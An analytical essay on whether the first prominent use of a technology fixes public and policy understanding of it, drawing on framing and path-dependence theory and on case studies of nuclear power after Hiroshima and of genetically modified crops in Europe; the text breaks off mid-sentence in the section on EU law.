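# How the first prominent uses of an AI capability shape public and policy understanding of it

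## What the claim says and how it can be tested

People usually learn about a new technology through one striking use of it. Most people first saw AI-made video in faked clips of celebrities, although film studios use the same methods for dubbing and special effects. Someone who knows only the fakes may well conclude that the technology exists to deceive. A legislator who believes this may write a rule against deception that also restricts dubbing studios, or one that misses harms involving no deception.

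The first prominent use of a capability is the one through which most people or lawmakers first hear of it, and it is often not the earliest use. Together, research in political science, law and psychology makes it plausible that the first prominent use of a technology fixes a lasting idea of what the technology is, and that this idea distorts the rules governments make for it. This claim is rather hard to test.

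### Three links

The claim has three linked parts. The first prominent use of an AI capability gives people a mental model, meaning a simplified idea they use to predict what the technology does and what could go wrong. That model lasts even after other uses become common, and it influences later rules so that they suit the first use better than they suit the technology as a whole.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. For example, people may get a firm idea of thinking machines from films before any real machine makes the news. That idea may last for decades and influence the law, but no prominent use formed it.

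Pesticides show a model that formed, moved policy and then died. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, recall that in 1957 officials at the US Department of Agriculture convinced others that they could eradicate the fire ant, and that the government went on to spray almost the whole of the South from the air. Two decades later the public associated pesticides with cancer and toxic waste. Smoking went from glamorous to unhealthy in about three. (Twenty years is still long enough to write a good many laws, so it matters more how long an idea lasted than whether it lasted for ever.)

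The public may also form a crude idea of a technology and keep it without affecting the rules, because the public seldom writes them, and lawmakers and their advisers may not share that idea. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) describes how small circles of officials and interest groups settle most policy out of public view, partly by presenting the issues as too dull or too technical for anyone else.

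The word "bends" also implies distortion. A rule based closely on a prominent use can still be a good rule if most of the harm comes from that use. The rule is distorted only if it covers harmless uses, or misses harmful ones, because its drafters had one example in mind.

### Frame, exemplar, policy image, path dependence

A frame is a way of describing an issue that stresses some considerations and leaves out others. This is close to Robert Entman's account of selection and salience, in which a writer picks out some aspects of reality and makes them more noticeable, and so promotes a view of what the problem is, who caused it and what to do about it. Other fields use the word differently. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, traces its use in linguistics, psychology and media studies, and warns that loose definitions can lead researchers to credit frames with effects that the theory does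 not support.

The overview *Framing Theory* separates equivalency frames, which put logically identical content into different words, from emphasis frames, which highlight different considerations that may all be relevant. Prominent uses of an AI capability belong with emphasis frames, because a report on faked celebrities and a report on dubbing contain different facts and both can be accurate.

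An exemplar is a single vivid case that people use to judge a whole category. *Framing Theory* lists exemplars, along with metaphors and catch-phrases, as devices that condense an issue, so a journalist can convey a frame by choosing which case to report.

A policy image, a term from Baumgartner and Jones, is the shared understanding of an issue among the officials, experts and journalists who deal with it. Unlike a mental model, which belongs to one person, a policy image belongs to a group that can defend it. Cairney explains that insiders who agree on an image can keep rivals out for years, but that this arrangement tends to collapse when outside attention rises and the excluded groups take the issue elsewhere, such as to a court or another legislative committee.

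Path dependence is a process in which early choices make later alternatives costlier, so that an accidental start can have lasting effects. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, notes that the concept began as the idea that a small initial advantage or a few random shocks could change the course of history. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back together with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. With *R* red and *B* black balls in the urn, the chance of drawing red is

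$$\frac{R}{R+B}.$$

The first draw takes red's share from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, one more draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles, but it can settle almost anywhere, and the first few draws, which are mostly luck, have the most influence on where.

Pierson reserves the term "path dependence" for processes like this one, in which each step along a path makes that path harder to leave. The looser idea that "history matters" applies to nearly everything.

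### From an example to a law

Four mechanisms could turn an early example into a lasting rule. The first is memory. People tend to judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can recall an instance, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. If someone has heard of only one use of a technology, that use is the one they will recall. Lawyers do this too. In *AI is Like…* (2023), a review of comparisons for AI from the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas cites the legal scholar Mandel's argument that this heuristic leads people to see new technologies, and new disputes about them, through existing frames.

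People then interpret new facts through the opinion they already hold. Pierson, drawing on cognitive psychology and organisational theory, describes "mental maps" that lead people to absorb confirming information and filter out the rest. The problem is worse in politics than in commerce, because a voter who misunderstands a technology may never get a clear signal of the mistake, whereas a shopper who buys a bad product usually finds out soon.

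Next, a legislature defines which systems a rule covers, and the drafters naturally rely on features of the systems they know. The defined category stands in for the harm that lawmakers want to prevent, but it can fail to match that harm, either because the drafters misunderstood the technology or because the technology changed. Maas calls this "governance misspecification". One of Maas's examples is the Outer Space Treaty, whose drafters restricted nuclear weapons in orbit and did not anticipate a later Soviet system that could place them in space without strictly putting them "in orbit". Another is the thresholds that US export controls used in the 1990s for "high-performance computers", which did not properly account for how fast computers were improving.

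Once the rule exists, companies hire compliance staff, regulators train inspectors, and lawyers learn the categories. Pierson lists four conditions that make a path reinforce itself: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations about which option will win. All four can apply to laws and institutions. Groups that have adapted to the rule have a reason to defend it whatever they now think of the example behind it, so it can remain in force after people have stopped believing the idea that produced it.

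Economists have disputed how much lock-in of this kind matters. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if people could have foreseen a better option, investors would generally have backed it, and that if nobody could have foreseen it, calling the result inefficient makes little sense. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for one, and that political institutions rarely face competitors ready to replace them. This seems right for laws, but it doesn't show that early accidents usually win, because the urn model leaves out outside shocks. Scandals, disasters and new products can abruptly shift real policies, as happened with pesticides.

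### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the problem of timing in 1980. Early on, people can still control a technology but cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

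Collingridge was writing about knowledge in general, but his argument extends easily to vivid examples. When a rule is still easy to write, lawmakers have few cases to go on, and the prominent use may be most of what they know, so it carries a lot of weight. Later they have hundreds of cases, and the prominent one would seem much less important, but by then companies and regulators have adapted to the rule. In terms of the urn, lawmakers make the easy decisions during the first few draws.

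The dilemma is less serious in practice than it sounds. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well since Collingridge wrote. One reason is that a new technology can pose familiar dangers. A new type of engine, for example, still emits air pollutants that chemists understand. Another is that engineers can build precaution into some systems from the start, as they have in civil aviation. Regulators have had more trouble with newly discovered causes of harm, with harms that depend on how people respond to an invention, and with capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. AI looks much more like these harder cases, though particular uses of it may not.

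Collingridge also proposed remedies. Genus and Stirling think later writers have undervalued several of them, such as keeping a range of technical options open and making experts less dogmatic. Later writers have paid more attention to his advice to prefer correctable decisions, which also applies to legal definitions. If an unlucky first example has shaped a definition, a regulator who can amend it in a few months will do less damage than one who must wait for a new treaty.

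### Maas's fifty-five comparisons

Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI from expert, political and public debate and sorted them into five themes: what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick), how it works (an agent, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (a weapon, a companion, an amplifier of misinformation) and what side effects it has (pollution, legal uncertainty, global catastrophe). Each comparison directs attention to some policies and away from others. For example, officials who regard AI as a product will turn to product safety law and may overlook risks that arise during development, before there is a product to inspect.

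Maas argues that such comparisons matter at five stages, from the laboratory to the courtroom.

| Stage | An example from Maas's review |
|---|---|
| Invention and investment | Soviet ideologues rejected the comparison of people with machines, and researchers there moved away from the pursuit of human-like thinking machines |
| Study of a technology's effects | The comparison of software code with legal text helped legal scholars to engage with the social effects of code |
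| Setting the regulatory agenda | Graphic accounts of injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but did less for the campaign against "killer robots" |
| Policymaking | Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms influenced early debates on nanotechnology |
| Legislation and court rulings | US law shields online services from liability for their users' posts; a court might extend the shield to a chatbot that it likens to a search engine, and refuse it to one that it regards as creating its own content |

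These are illustrations, and Maas does not measure how much difference the comparison made in each case. He is also cautious about the size of the effect, citing an experiment in which a change of metaphor shifted people's views on crime policy without overturning the majority. In their review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) similarly call linguistic framing powerful but its effects "not inevitable".

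If the first prominent use of AI fixed everyone's idea of it, the list should not contain 55 different ideas. Some plainly do come from a well-known use (deepfakes, meaning AI-made fakes of real people, appear under misinformation), but many, such as the brain and the alien, do not. Experts may use dozens of comparisons while most people have only one or two, but even those may change quickly. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, describes a study that gathered over 12,000 metaphors from a nationally representative US sample over twelve months. During that time, people came to describe AI as warmer, more human and less competent.

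### Rival explanations

A later rule may resemble an early use but have another cause. For AI, fiction is an obvious candidate. Maas points out that AI, unlike a technology such as blockchain, has decades of portrayals in popular culture and centuries of older stories about intelligent machines behind it. If people held an idea before the prominent use, that use can at most have revived it.

Values that people already hold can also make an image last. Mondou, Skogstad and Houle (2014) studied American biofuel policy to find out why damaging events and organised opposition do not always bring major change. One factor was how well the prevailing policy image fitted the country's core values. An image may therefore last because people like what it stands for rather than because it came first. Comparing countries helps separate these explanations, since the same news often reaches places with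 different values.

A rule may also reflect what the technology does, so people who knew the engineering but had never heard of the famous case might have written much the same rule.

Lobbying is harder to separate from the claim, because interest groups play a part in both explanations. Baumgartner and Jones describe industries that built favourable institutions around themselves while the public was enthusiastic about a new technology. In a case like that, the prominent use created an opportunity for new policy and the industry determined its content. The best evidence for separating the two influences is usually the wording of successive drafts and who proposed it.

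Then there are later events. A law passed ten years after a technology's debut may owe everything to an accident in year nine.

### Four questions for each case

Four questions turn the general claim into something that a particular history can support or contradict.

1. Which use became prominent? The evidence has to come from the time: news coverage, legislative hearings, polls. Anyone who starts from the finished rule and looks backwards will nearly always find some early use that resembles it.
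2. What idea of the technology did it leave? It is not enough that people remembered the use. They must have generalised from it to other uses, and ideally there should be some sign that they did not think this way before.
3. How long did the idea last? Polls or press coverage from several dates can show this. The survival of a law cannot, since interested groups may keep a law alive after almost everyone has abandoned the idea behind it.
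4. Which rule did it change, and how? This calls for a comparison with an earlier draft, another country or a similar technology that had a different debut. If the rule would have been the same anyway, the prominent use did not distort it, however famous it was.

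## Nuclear power after the atomic bomb

People who argue that a technology's first use permanently shapes how the public sees it usually cite nuclear power. Almost everyone outside physics first heard of nuclear energy in August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. Yet the American public welcomed nuclear power for most of the next 30 years. By the late 1970s millions of people feared power stations, which cannot explode the way a bomb does, but the long period of support makes it hard to attribute that fear directly to the bombings.

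### A law for a weapon

The bomb affected the law almost at once. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made whole categories of nuclear science "born secret", meaning the government classified them by default and released them only after review. The Act also gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material, which in effect stopped private companies from generating nuclear power.

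Congress wrote the law with only the bomb in mind. Some of its controls would probably have come anyway, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. But shutting out private firms went further than that danger required. Congress let them in eight years later, though it kept the secrecy rules.

Public feeling in those first years is harder to determine. Cartoonists drew the atom as a genie or a brutish giant, while one Valentine's card for 1946 rhymed "uranium" with "geranium". In August 1946 the *New Yorker* gave a whole issue to John Hersey's "Hiroshima", a 36,000-word article that, according to Power Magazine, affected many people's views of atomic energy for decades. It may have, but many of its readers must also have welcomed nuclear power in the 1950s.

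### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower promised in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. A publicity drive followed. Nautilus' *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power* reports that William Laurence and Waldemar Kaempffert ran their own campaign in the *New York Times* about the wonders of the atom. On Labor Day 1954 Eisenhower appeared on television to signal a radio-controlled bulldozer to break ground for the country's first commercial nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. SourceWatch's *Spinning the Bomb*, a hostile account of the industry's publicity, says he gave the signal by waving a "magic wand". It also describes a promise that a pea-sized lump of uranium could drive a car to the moon and back. By 1955, according to Baumgartner and Jones, Americans believed that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap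 to meter".

The bomb does not seem to have fixed people's idea of nuclear energy, even in Hiroshima, where its influence should have been strongest. An Atoms for Peace exhibition opened there in 1956, and Zwigenberg, in *The Coming of a Second Sun*, treats it as part of Japan's embrace of nuclear power. The country went on to build more than fifty reactors.

People may have learned from 1945 simply that the atom was astonishingly powerful, rather than that nuclear energy kills. Promoters of nuclear energy could present that power as a reason for hope. They did not need anyone to forget the bomb, because peaceful uses of the atom looked even better in comparison.

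Enthusiasm also affected the rules. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), created by the 1946 Act, was responsible for regulating civilian reactors as well as developing weapons and promoting commercial nuclear power. According to an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over regulation, the AEC devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion. In 1957 Congress also capped the industry's liability for accidents. People frightened by Hiroshima seem unlikely to have made either arrangement.

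### Seven ways to talk about a reactor

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced how this talk changed from 1945 to Chernobyl. They examined television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns, concentrating on events that prompted commentary. They sorted what they found into "interpretive packages", each roughly a frame along with the slogans and images that usually accompany it.

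Two of the seven packages favoured nuclear power. "Progress" tied it to society's commitment to technical development and economic growth, and "energy independence" presented it as a way to stop relying on foreign oil. Four were critical:

- "Soft paths": small-scale renewable energy suits people and nature better.
- "Public accountability": companies run the industry for profit and officials fail to check them.
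- "Not cost effective": the plants are a bad investment.
- "Runaway": nobody really controls the technology any more.

The last package, "devil's bargain", combined real benefits with a price that would come due later.

Until the late 1960s, the mass media presented nuclear power almost entirely as progress. This view was so dominant that the national media paid very little attention when part of the core melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit in October 1966. A partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 became one of the biggest stories of the year. The two accidents aren't fully comparable, because far more fuel melted at Three Mile Island and over 100,000 people left their homes. But journalists in 1966 also had no ready story that made a reactor accident significant, and by 1979 critics had given them several.

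Energy independence became prominent after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, just as the critical packages were gaining ground. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the public accountability and runaway packages became dominant, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*. *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare", and reporters looked for construction flaws and bad management at other plants. Chernobyl strengthened both packages.

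Gamson and Modigliani treated the media and public opinion as parallel systems in which people make sense of an issue, so their coding cannot prove that coverage changed minds. It also misses whatever the media ignored. The thesis *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* applies a similar method to 34 years of anti-nuclear rhetoric, starting with a package called "Pandora's Box", and presents evidence of such rhetoric beyond what the media reported. So there were opponents in the 1950s, even if few Americans heard them.

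### The turn around 1970

The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones write that two decades after the promise of electricity "too cheap to meter", Americans believed just as firmly that nuclear power was dangerous and "somehow devious". They coded decades of magazine and newspaper coverage and compared the results with congressional, regulatory and stock market records. Hostile articles in popular magazines began to outnumber favourable ones around the end of the 1960s. Pajo independently found a break at 1969 in a sample of *New York Times* coverage of nuclear waste from 1945 to the end of George W. Bush's presidency.

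The policy image changed along with who made the decisions. Until then, the AEC, the industry and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had settled most nuclear policy among themselves. Opponents who could not influence that group went to court, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the AEC to take proper account of the environmental effects of new plants. Other congressional committees began holding their own hearings. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, separating regulation from promotion, and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

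Baumgartner and Jones call this kind of change "subsystem collapse". By their definition, quoted in *Subsystem collapse*, it lets interests "not generally supportive of the involved industry" intrude in policymaking "in critical ways". In nuclear power, bad publicity gave outside politicians a reason to take an interest, their hearings produced more bad publicity, and regulators under scrutiny added requirements that made plants slower and more expensive to build.

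This account also helps explain why the change was so abrupt. Baumgartner and Jones argue that every policy has competing images but that public attention tends to settle on one at a time. The dangers of radiation were publicly known in 1955, but most people weren't thinking about them in connection with power stations.

All of this happened before the famous accidents. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors five years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, and the plants still under construction in 1979 were old orders. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) nonetheless dates the halt in nuclear building to the accident, as many people do. Money had a lot to do with the earlier drop in orders. Reactor costs were rising, and after the oil shock of 1973 demand for electricity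 grew much more slowly than utilities had planned for. Some of the drop therefore reflected conditions that discouraged building any large power station in 1975, rather than a judgment about nuclear power itself.

### Three Mile Island in the polls

On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and overheated. More than forty polls followed in the next ten months, and Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* compares them with earlier ones. Before the accident, Harris found that supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points. The lead fell to one point after the accident, recovered to 19 by August, dipped again when a presidential commission reported in October, and stood at 12 in January 1980. The accident therefore cut the lead by about half, which is less than the coverage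 might suggest.

Views on safety changed even less. Between October 1978 and the week after the accident, the share who called the plants "not so safe" rose from 28 to 30 per cent, and the share who called them very or somewhat safe rose from 64 to 67 per cent, presumably because fewer people were undecided.

In October 1978, five months before the accident, Harris found that 56 per cent of people opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35 per cent favoured one, a sharp reversal of its earlier results. Another poll repeated the question just after the accident and found virtually no further change. Many people had already turned against nuclear power, at least near their homes, and those who had not could point out that nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked.

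(The same polls are a warning about percentages. Across twelve questions that mentioned both new plants and safety, opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much reassurance the wording contained.)

In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. In an article on the press and nuclear risk, the Los Angeles Times (1994) treated the disaster as adding to a fear that began with Hiroshima, and quoted an interviewee for whom any mention of nuclear power evoked "echoes of the bomb".

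### Slovic's rankings

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had been measuring such fears since the 1970s. They asked four groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk: 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), 30 college students, 25 members of the Active Club (a business and professional club), and 15 specialists in risk assessment. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) gives the rankings, and a few appear below, with 1 as the riskiest.

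| | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths per year quite closely. The League members and students ranked nuclear power first, even though they thought it killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. They were thinking about a possible nuclear disaster, which they expected to be enormous.

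Slovic found that people rate a hazard as riskier when it seems uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, a group of traits he calls "dread". They also worry more about hazards that are new, invisible and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power ranked near the extreme on both sets of traits. The researchers collected these rankings before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident cannot have caused them.

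A nuclear weapon has nearly all the qualities on Slovic's list, and the bomb may well have given people their picture of a reactor disaster. But if the bomb had caused their fear of nuclear power, one would expect them to fear radiation in general. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reviews surveys from the United States and elsewhere in which people rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and medical X-rays and natural radon gas as much lower ones. Most radiation experts think the public overrates the risk from nuclear power and underrates the risk from X-rays and radon.

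The public met X-rays as a medical marvel fifty years before Hiroshima, so their acceptance is also consistent with the view that first uses shape attitudes. Radon is a better test. Most Americans first heard of it in the 1980s, when officials warned that it was seeping into their houses and causing lung cancer, yet people were mostly unconcerned. Slovic's explanation rests on trust in whoever manages the risk and on the benefits people see in return, among other things. Patients tend to trust their doctors, and no company produces household radon for profit.

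### The submarine in the power station

This history includes military uses other than the bomb. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) uses nuclear power to illustrate path dependence in hardware. Most of the world's reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The main alternatives used heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, or gas cooling. According to *Pressuring light water* in Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, and the reasons for choosing light water were largely not technological.

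The largest of those factors was the US Navy. It wanted a reactor that would fit inside a submarine, chose a light-water design, and spent heavily on developing it. The reactor at Shippingport, where Eisenhower's bulldozer broke ground, came from a cancelled aircraft carrier project. When a civilian market appeared, light water had a long head start and American companies already knew how to build it. By the time other designs were ready to compete, utilities, suppliers and regulators had organised around light water.

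A toy calculation shows how strong such a head start can be. Suppose that each doubling of the number of reactors built cuts the cost of the next one by 10 per cent. The sixteenth light-water reactor, four doublings on, then costs

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

of what the first one did. A rival design whose first reactor costs 30 per cent less than light water's first would still lose the sale, and every lost sale widens the gap. Real American reactors got dearer during the 1970s, so the advantage probably lay less in falling prices than in trained engineers, existing suppliers and designs that regulators had seen before.

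Gans adds an argument about knowledge. In Gans's economic model, people can learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. If the initial probability of harm is $\mu$ and a share $I$ of the economy adopts the technology without seeing any harm, the probability falls to

$$\frac{\mu(1-I)}{\mu(1-I)+(1-\mu)}.$$

With $\mu = 0.4$ and half the economy using the technology, the probability of harm drops to 0.25, while an unused rival stays at 0.4. The established design looks safer because people have tried it. If it later proves harmful, the rival is still undeveloped and unknown. Gans also finds that putting more research into the leading technology can be better than spreading it around, because enough improvement may outweigh the harm. Staying with light water after 1979 was therefore not obviously a mistake.

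It is also debatable whether light water was originally the worse choice. Cowan describes it as a technology people considered inferior, and Gans, restating Cowan, says heavy water had lower running costs at first and was probably safer. But no other design received as much money or experience, so there is no comparison that would settle the question.

The Navy's choice of reactor design has lasted much longer than public attitudes toward nuclear power. Americans went from enthusiasm to alarm in about twenty years, whereas light-water reactors still dominated the market after Chernobyl, some thirty years after the Navy chose them. The submarine shaped the industry without influencing public opinion. It was an early use but never the prominent one, since hardly anyone who worried about a local reactor in 1978 was thinking about submarines. Early uses can become locked in through engineers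 and reactor orders even when the public is unaware of them.

### Bomb, accidents or values

Opinion has since turned back in favour of nuclear power. According to Big Think, the change in the United States began around 2001, when George W. Bush's administration revived the case for nuclear power as a source of energy independence. Gallup found 44 per cent in favour of nuclear energy in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025. The Pew Research Center found 59 per cent in favour of building more plants in 2025, up from 43 per cent in 2020. People knew about Hiroshima throughout, and by 2025 they also knew about Chernobyl and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

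The main problem with the bomb as an explanation is that it is a constant, so it cannot by itself account for support for nuclear power that was high in 1955, low in the 1980s and high again in 2025. Pesticides went from being admired to being feared over almost the same two decades as nuclear power, although no bomb preceded them. Whatever turned people against DDT probably helped turn them against reactors too.

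Accidents explain the sharp drops better than the long decline. Their effect also depended on whether the public was ready to be alarmed, as the lack of outcry over the Fermi reactor suggests. Chernobyl and Fukushima were large enough to matter regardless, but even Fukushima's effects varied by country. Opposition rose across most of the world after Fukushima, but the rise was brief in France, which depends on nuclear power more than any other country. Germany, with a much older and stronger anti-nuclear tradition, closed its last reactors in 2023.

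The remaining explanation, values, fits the timing best. These include how much people trust officials and companies and what they are willing to risk for growth or clean air. The American turn coincided with the rise of the environmental movement and a general loss of faith in government, and differences in values also help explain why France and Germany reacted so differently to the same news. But "values" is broad enough to explain almost any change after the fact, and a fair part of the recent recovery may just reflect worry about electricity bills and the climate.

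The bomb still helps explain why the fear was so strong once it arrived. Slovic's respondents expected few deaths from nuclear power in a normal year and a catastrophe in a bad one, and images of mushroom clouds very likely contributed to that. But the rule that most clearly shows the bomb's influence is the Act of 1946, which Congress wrote within a year of Hiroshima, when it had almost no other evidence to rely on.

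## Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have changed directly in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. British shoppers began buying food made from them in February 1996 with little controversy, but a different product caused one at the end of that year. The first GM food sold in Britain was therefore not the one that became famous, whereas the atomic bomb was both the first use of nuclear energy and the famous one.

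### Tomato paste and soya beans

The British supermarket chain Sainsbury's announced in a press release dated 4 February 1996, *Genetically Modified Tomato Puree*, that 100 of its shops were selling tins of paste made from GM tomatoes. Don Grierson's group at the University of Nottingham had found a gene that softens ripe fruit and worked out how to silence it, and the company Zeneca had used this work to make a tomato that rotted less. The label stated that the fruit was genetically modified and that the change reduced waste and saved energy, according to Chemistry World's *Zeneca brought puree from genetically modified tomatoes onto UK supermarket shelves*. Shoppers could buy 170 grams of the GM paste for 29p, but only 142 grams of the ordinary kind for the same price, according to Goddard's *A puree genius at his work* (1998).

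People bought the tomato paste. In October 1996 a minister told Parliament that Britain had imported 900,000 cans in the previous five years, and no other food from a GM crop (Hansard, 1996). The Independent's *Experts approve genetically altered tomatoes* reports that the paste took half the market at Sainsbury's and Safeway, the two chains that stocked it. The calm reception may have been partly luck. Goddard notes that the launch coincided with the height of the protests against a new road at Newbury, and seems to have caught environmental campaigners off guard.

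Monsanto, an American seed and chemical company, had engineered a soya bean to survive its weedkiller, Roundup, so that farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. According to Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, the European Commission approved the bean in April 1996 over the objections of member states. In late October the British minister could still say that no soya product on sale contained it, but by the end of the year American ships were unloading unlabelled cargoes of soya and maize that included GM crops. Both go into so many processed foods that shoppers could hardly avoid them. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, dates Greenpeace's first Europe-wide campaign against GM food to these shipments.

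Nobody had broken a labelling rule, because British officials normally required a label only if a GM food differed significantly from the ordinary version in composition, nutrition or use, contained live GM organisms or an unexpected allergen, or seemed likely to raise ethical concerns.

The timing was very bad for Monsanto. In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle, could threaten people who ate beef. For years it had told the public otherwise, on scientific advice. In April the Commission approved Monsanto's soya, also on scientific advice.

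The paste kept selling well for two years after the mad cow crisis, so the crisis did not by itself turn the British against GM food. Grierson, who invented the paste and stood to earn royalties from it, credited the label, which let people choose, and harshly criticized Monsanto for mixing its GM soybeans with ordinary ones. But the paste was also cheaper, and it came from a British university and was sold in familiar shops. The soya offered shoppers no benefit, and they could eat it without knowing. Sales figures can't show which of these differences mattered most.

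The soya's poor reputation eventually spread to the tomato paste. In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that feeding GM potatoes to rats had produced biological effects, which might come from genetic engineering itself. Independent analysis later contradicted this. *The case of the FLAVR SAVR tomato* (*California Agriculture*, 2000) reports that sales of the paste dropped sharply that autumn, and that a House of Commons committee traced the drop to the broadcast. Both chains then dropped GM ingredients from their own brands, and the paste disappeared after sales of about 1.8 million cans. Worry about potatoes that were not on sale had helped to end sales of a tomato product that people liked. This is an example of spillover, in which people apply a judgement about one product to others in the same category. Researchers have also studied spillover in experiments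 on opinions about GM foods.

The Flavr Savr, a slow-softening tomato from the Californian company Calgene, is another candidate for the first prominent use. It went on sale in the United States in 1994, and according to *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling*, some people see it as the origin of the narrative against GM food in Europe and elsewhere. Goddard called it probably the best-known GM food even in 1998. But most of Europe's controversies over GM food began in 1997, and campaigners targeted soya and maize. Any impression the tomato left was weak until GM soya arrived.

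### Frankenstein food

The idea that took hold was that GM crops serve the companies that sell seed and chemicals, and that they carry risks those companies and the authorities are hiding or have failed to notice. Seifert describes the campaigners' story as one of arrogant American corporations forcing potentially dangerous products on consumers. The herbicide-tolerant bean closely fitted the first part of this idea, because Monsanto sold both the seed and the weedkiller.

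The second part had more to do with beef than with soya, because officials had just been wrong about a risk in beef that shoppers could not see or taste. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* also cites an earlier scandal, in which hospitals in several countries gave patients blood contaminated with HIV and courts later convicted officials. Europeans who distrusted an official assurance about soya in 1996 were reasoning from recent experience, though that experience had nothing to do with genetics.

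The British popular press wrote of "Frankenstein food". An American professor had already coined "Frankenfood" in a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*. In Austria people put the prefix "Gen-" in front of anything connected with biotechnology, as though genes were a contaminant. Yet most Europeans did not reject genetic engineering as a whole. Diabetics were already injecting insulin made by GM microbes, and Seifert reports that the public came to distinguish "red" biotechnology, used in medicine, from "green" biotechnology, used in farming, and valued only the first. A vivid case can evidently shape opinion of one category of uses without shaping opinion of everything that uses the same method.

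Different countries also had different first encounters. *Biotechnology*, a book on the controversy, names the two most prominent events as GM soya and Dolly, the cloned sheep whose birth Scottish scientists announced in February 1997. According to Seifert, the Greek and Italian mass public first encountered biotechnology through Dolly. Austrians began with a scandal over their first field trial, in spring 1996, and the Irish with activists who destroyed theirs. All these countries ended up hostile to GM food. Either the soya, which reached all of them, mattered more than their first encounters, or people were already inclined to dislike GM food and any trigger would have turned them against it.

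Spain, Portugal and Finland count against the first of these explanations. They received the same soya through the same common market, but GM food did not become a major issue in any of them. Spanish farmers began growing GM crops on a large scale in 1998, as the controversy elsewhere approached its peak.

Opinion has since softened, though it is unclear by how much. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* compares EU surveys in which 63 per cent of people in 2005, 66 per cent in 2010 and 27 per cent in 2019 said they worried about GM ingredients in food. The pollsters may have changed the wording of the question between surveys, so the 39-point fall from 2010 probably overstates the change. Even so, the worry lasted for at least fourteen years after the soya arrived.

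### A law older than the crops

The Commission proposed the EU's law on GM crops in 1988. Governments in what was then the European Community adopted it as the European Union's *Directive 1990/220* (1990) in April 1990, six years before either the paste or the soya. The directive defined a GM organism as one whose genetic material had been changed in a way that does not happen through mating or the natural reshuffling of genes.

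European law regulated crops by how they were made. A company had to submit each new GM plant for a separate risk assessment, whatever the plant was like. Legislators exempted plants bred by exposing seeds to radiation or harsh chemicals to cause random mutations, which breeders had been doing for decades. Two plants with the same DNA could therefore fall under different rules.

The early products can't have caused this, but Skogstad's account of two rival views in the 1980s helps explain it. Most of the biotechnology industry and many scientists held that genetic engineering posed no special risk and needed no special law, and this view prevailed in Brussels early in the decade. Green parties and environmental groups held that the method was new and its effects on nature possibly irreversible. They gained ground when Denmark and Germany began writing their own laws, which threatened the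 single European market. Once a common law was unavoidable, its contents depended on who had influence. The Commission's environment department wrote the proposal, the industry lobbied badly, and concern in the European Parliament was so strong that a five-year ban on selling certain products failed there by one vote.

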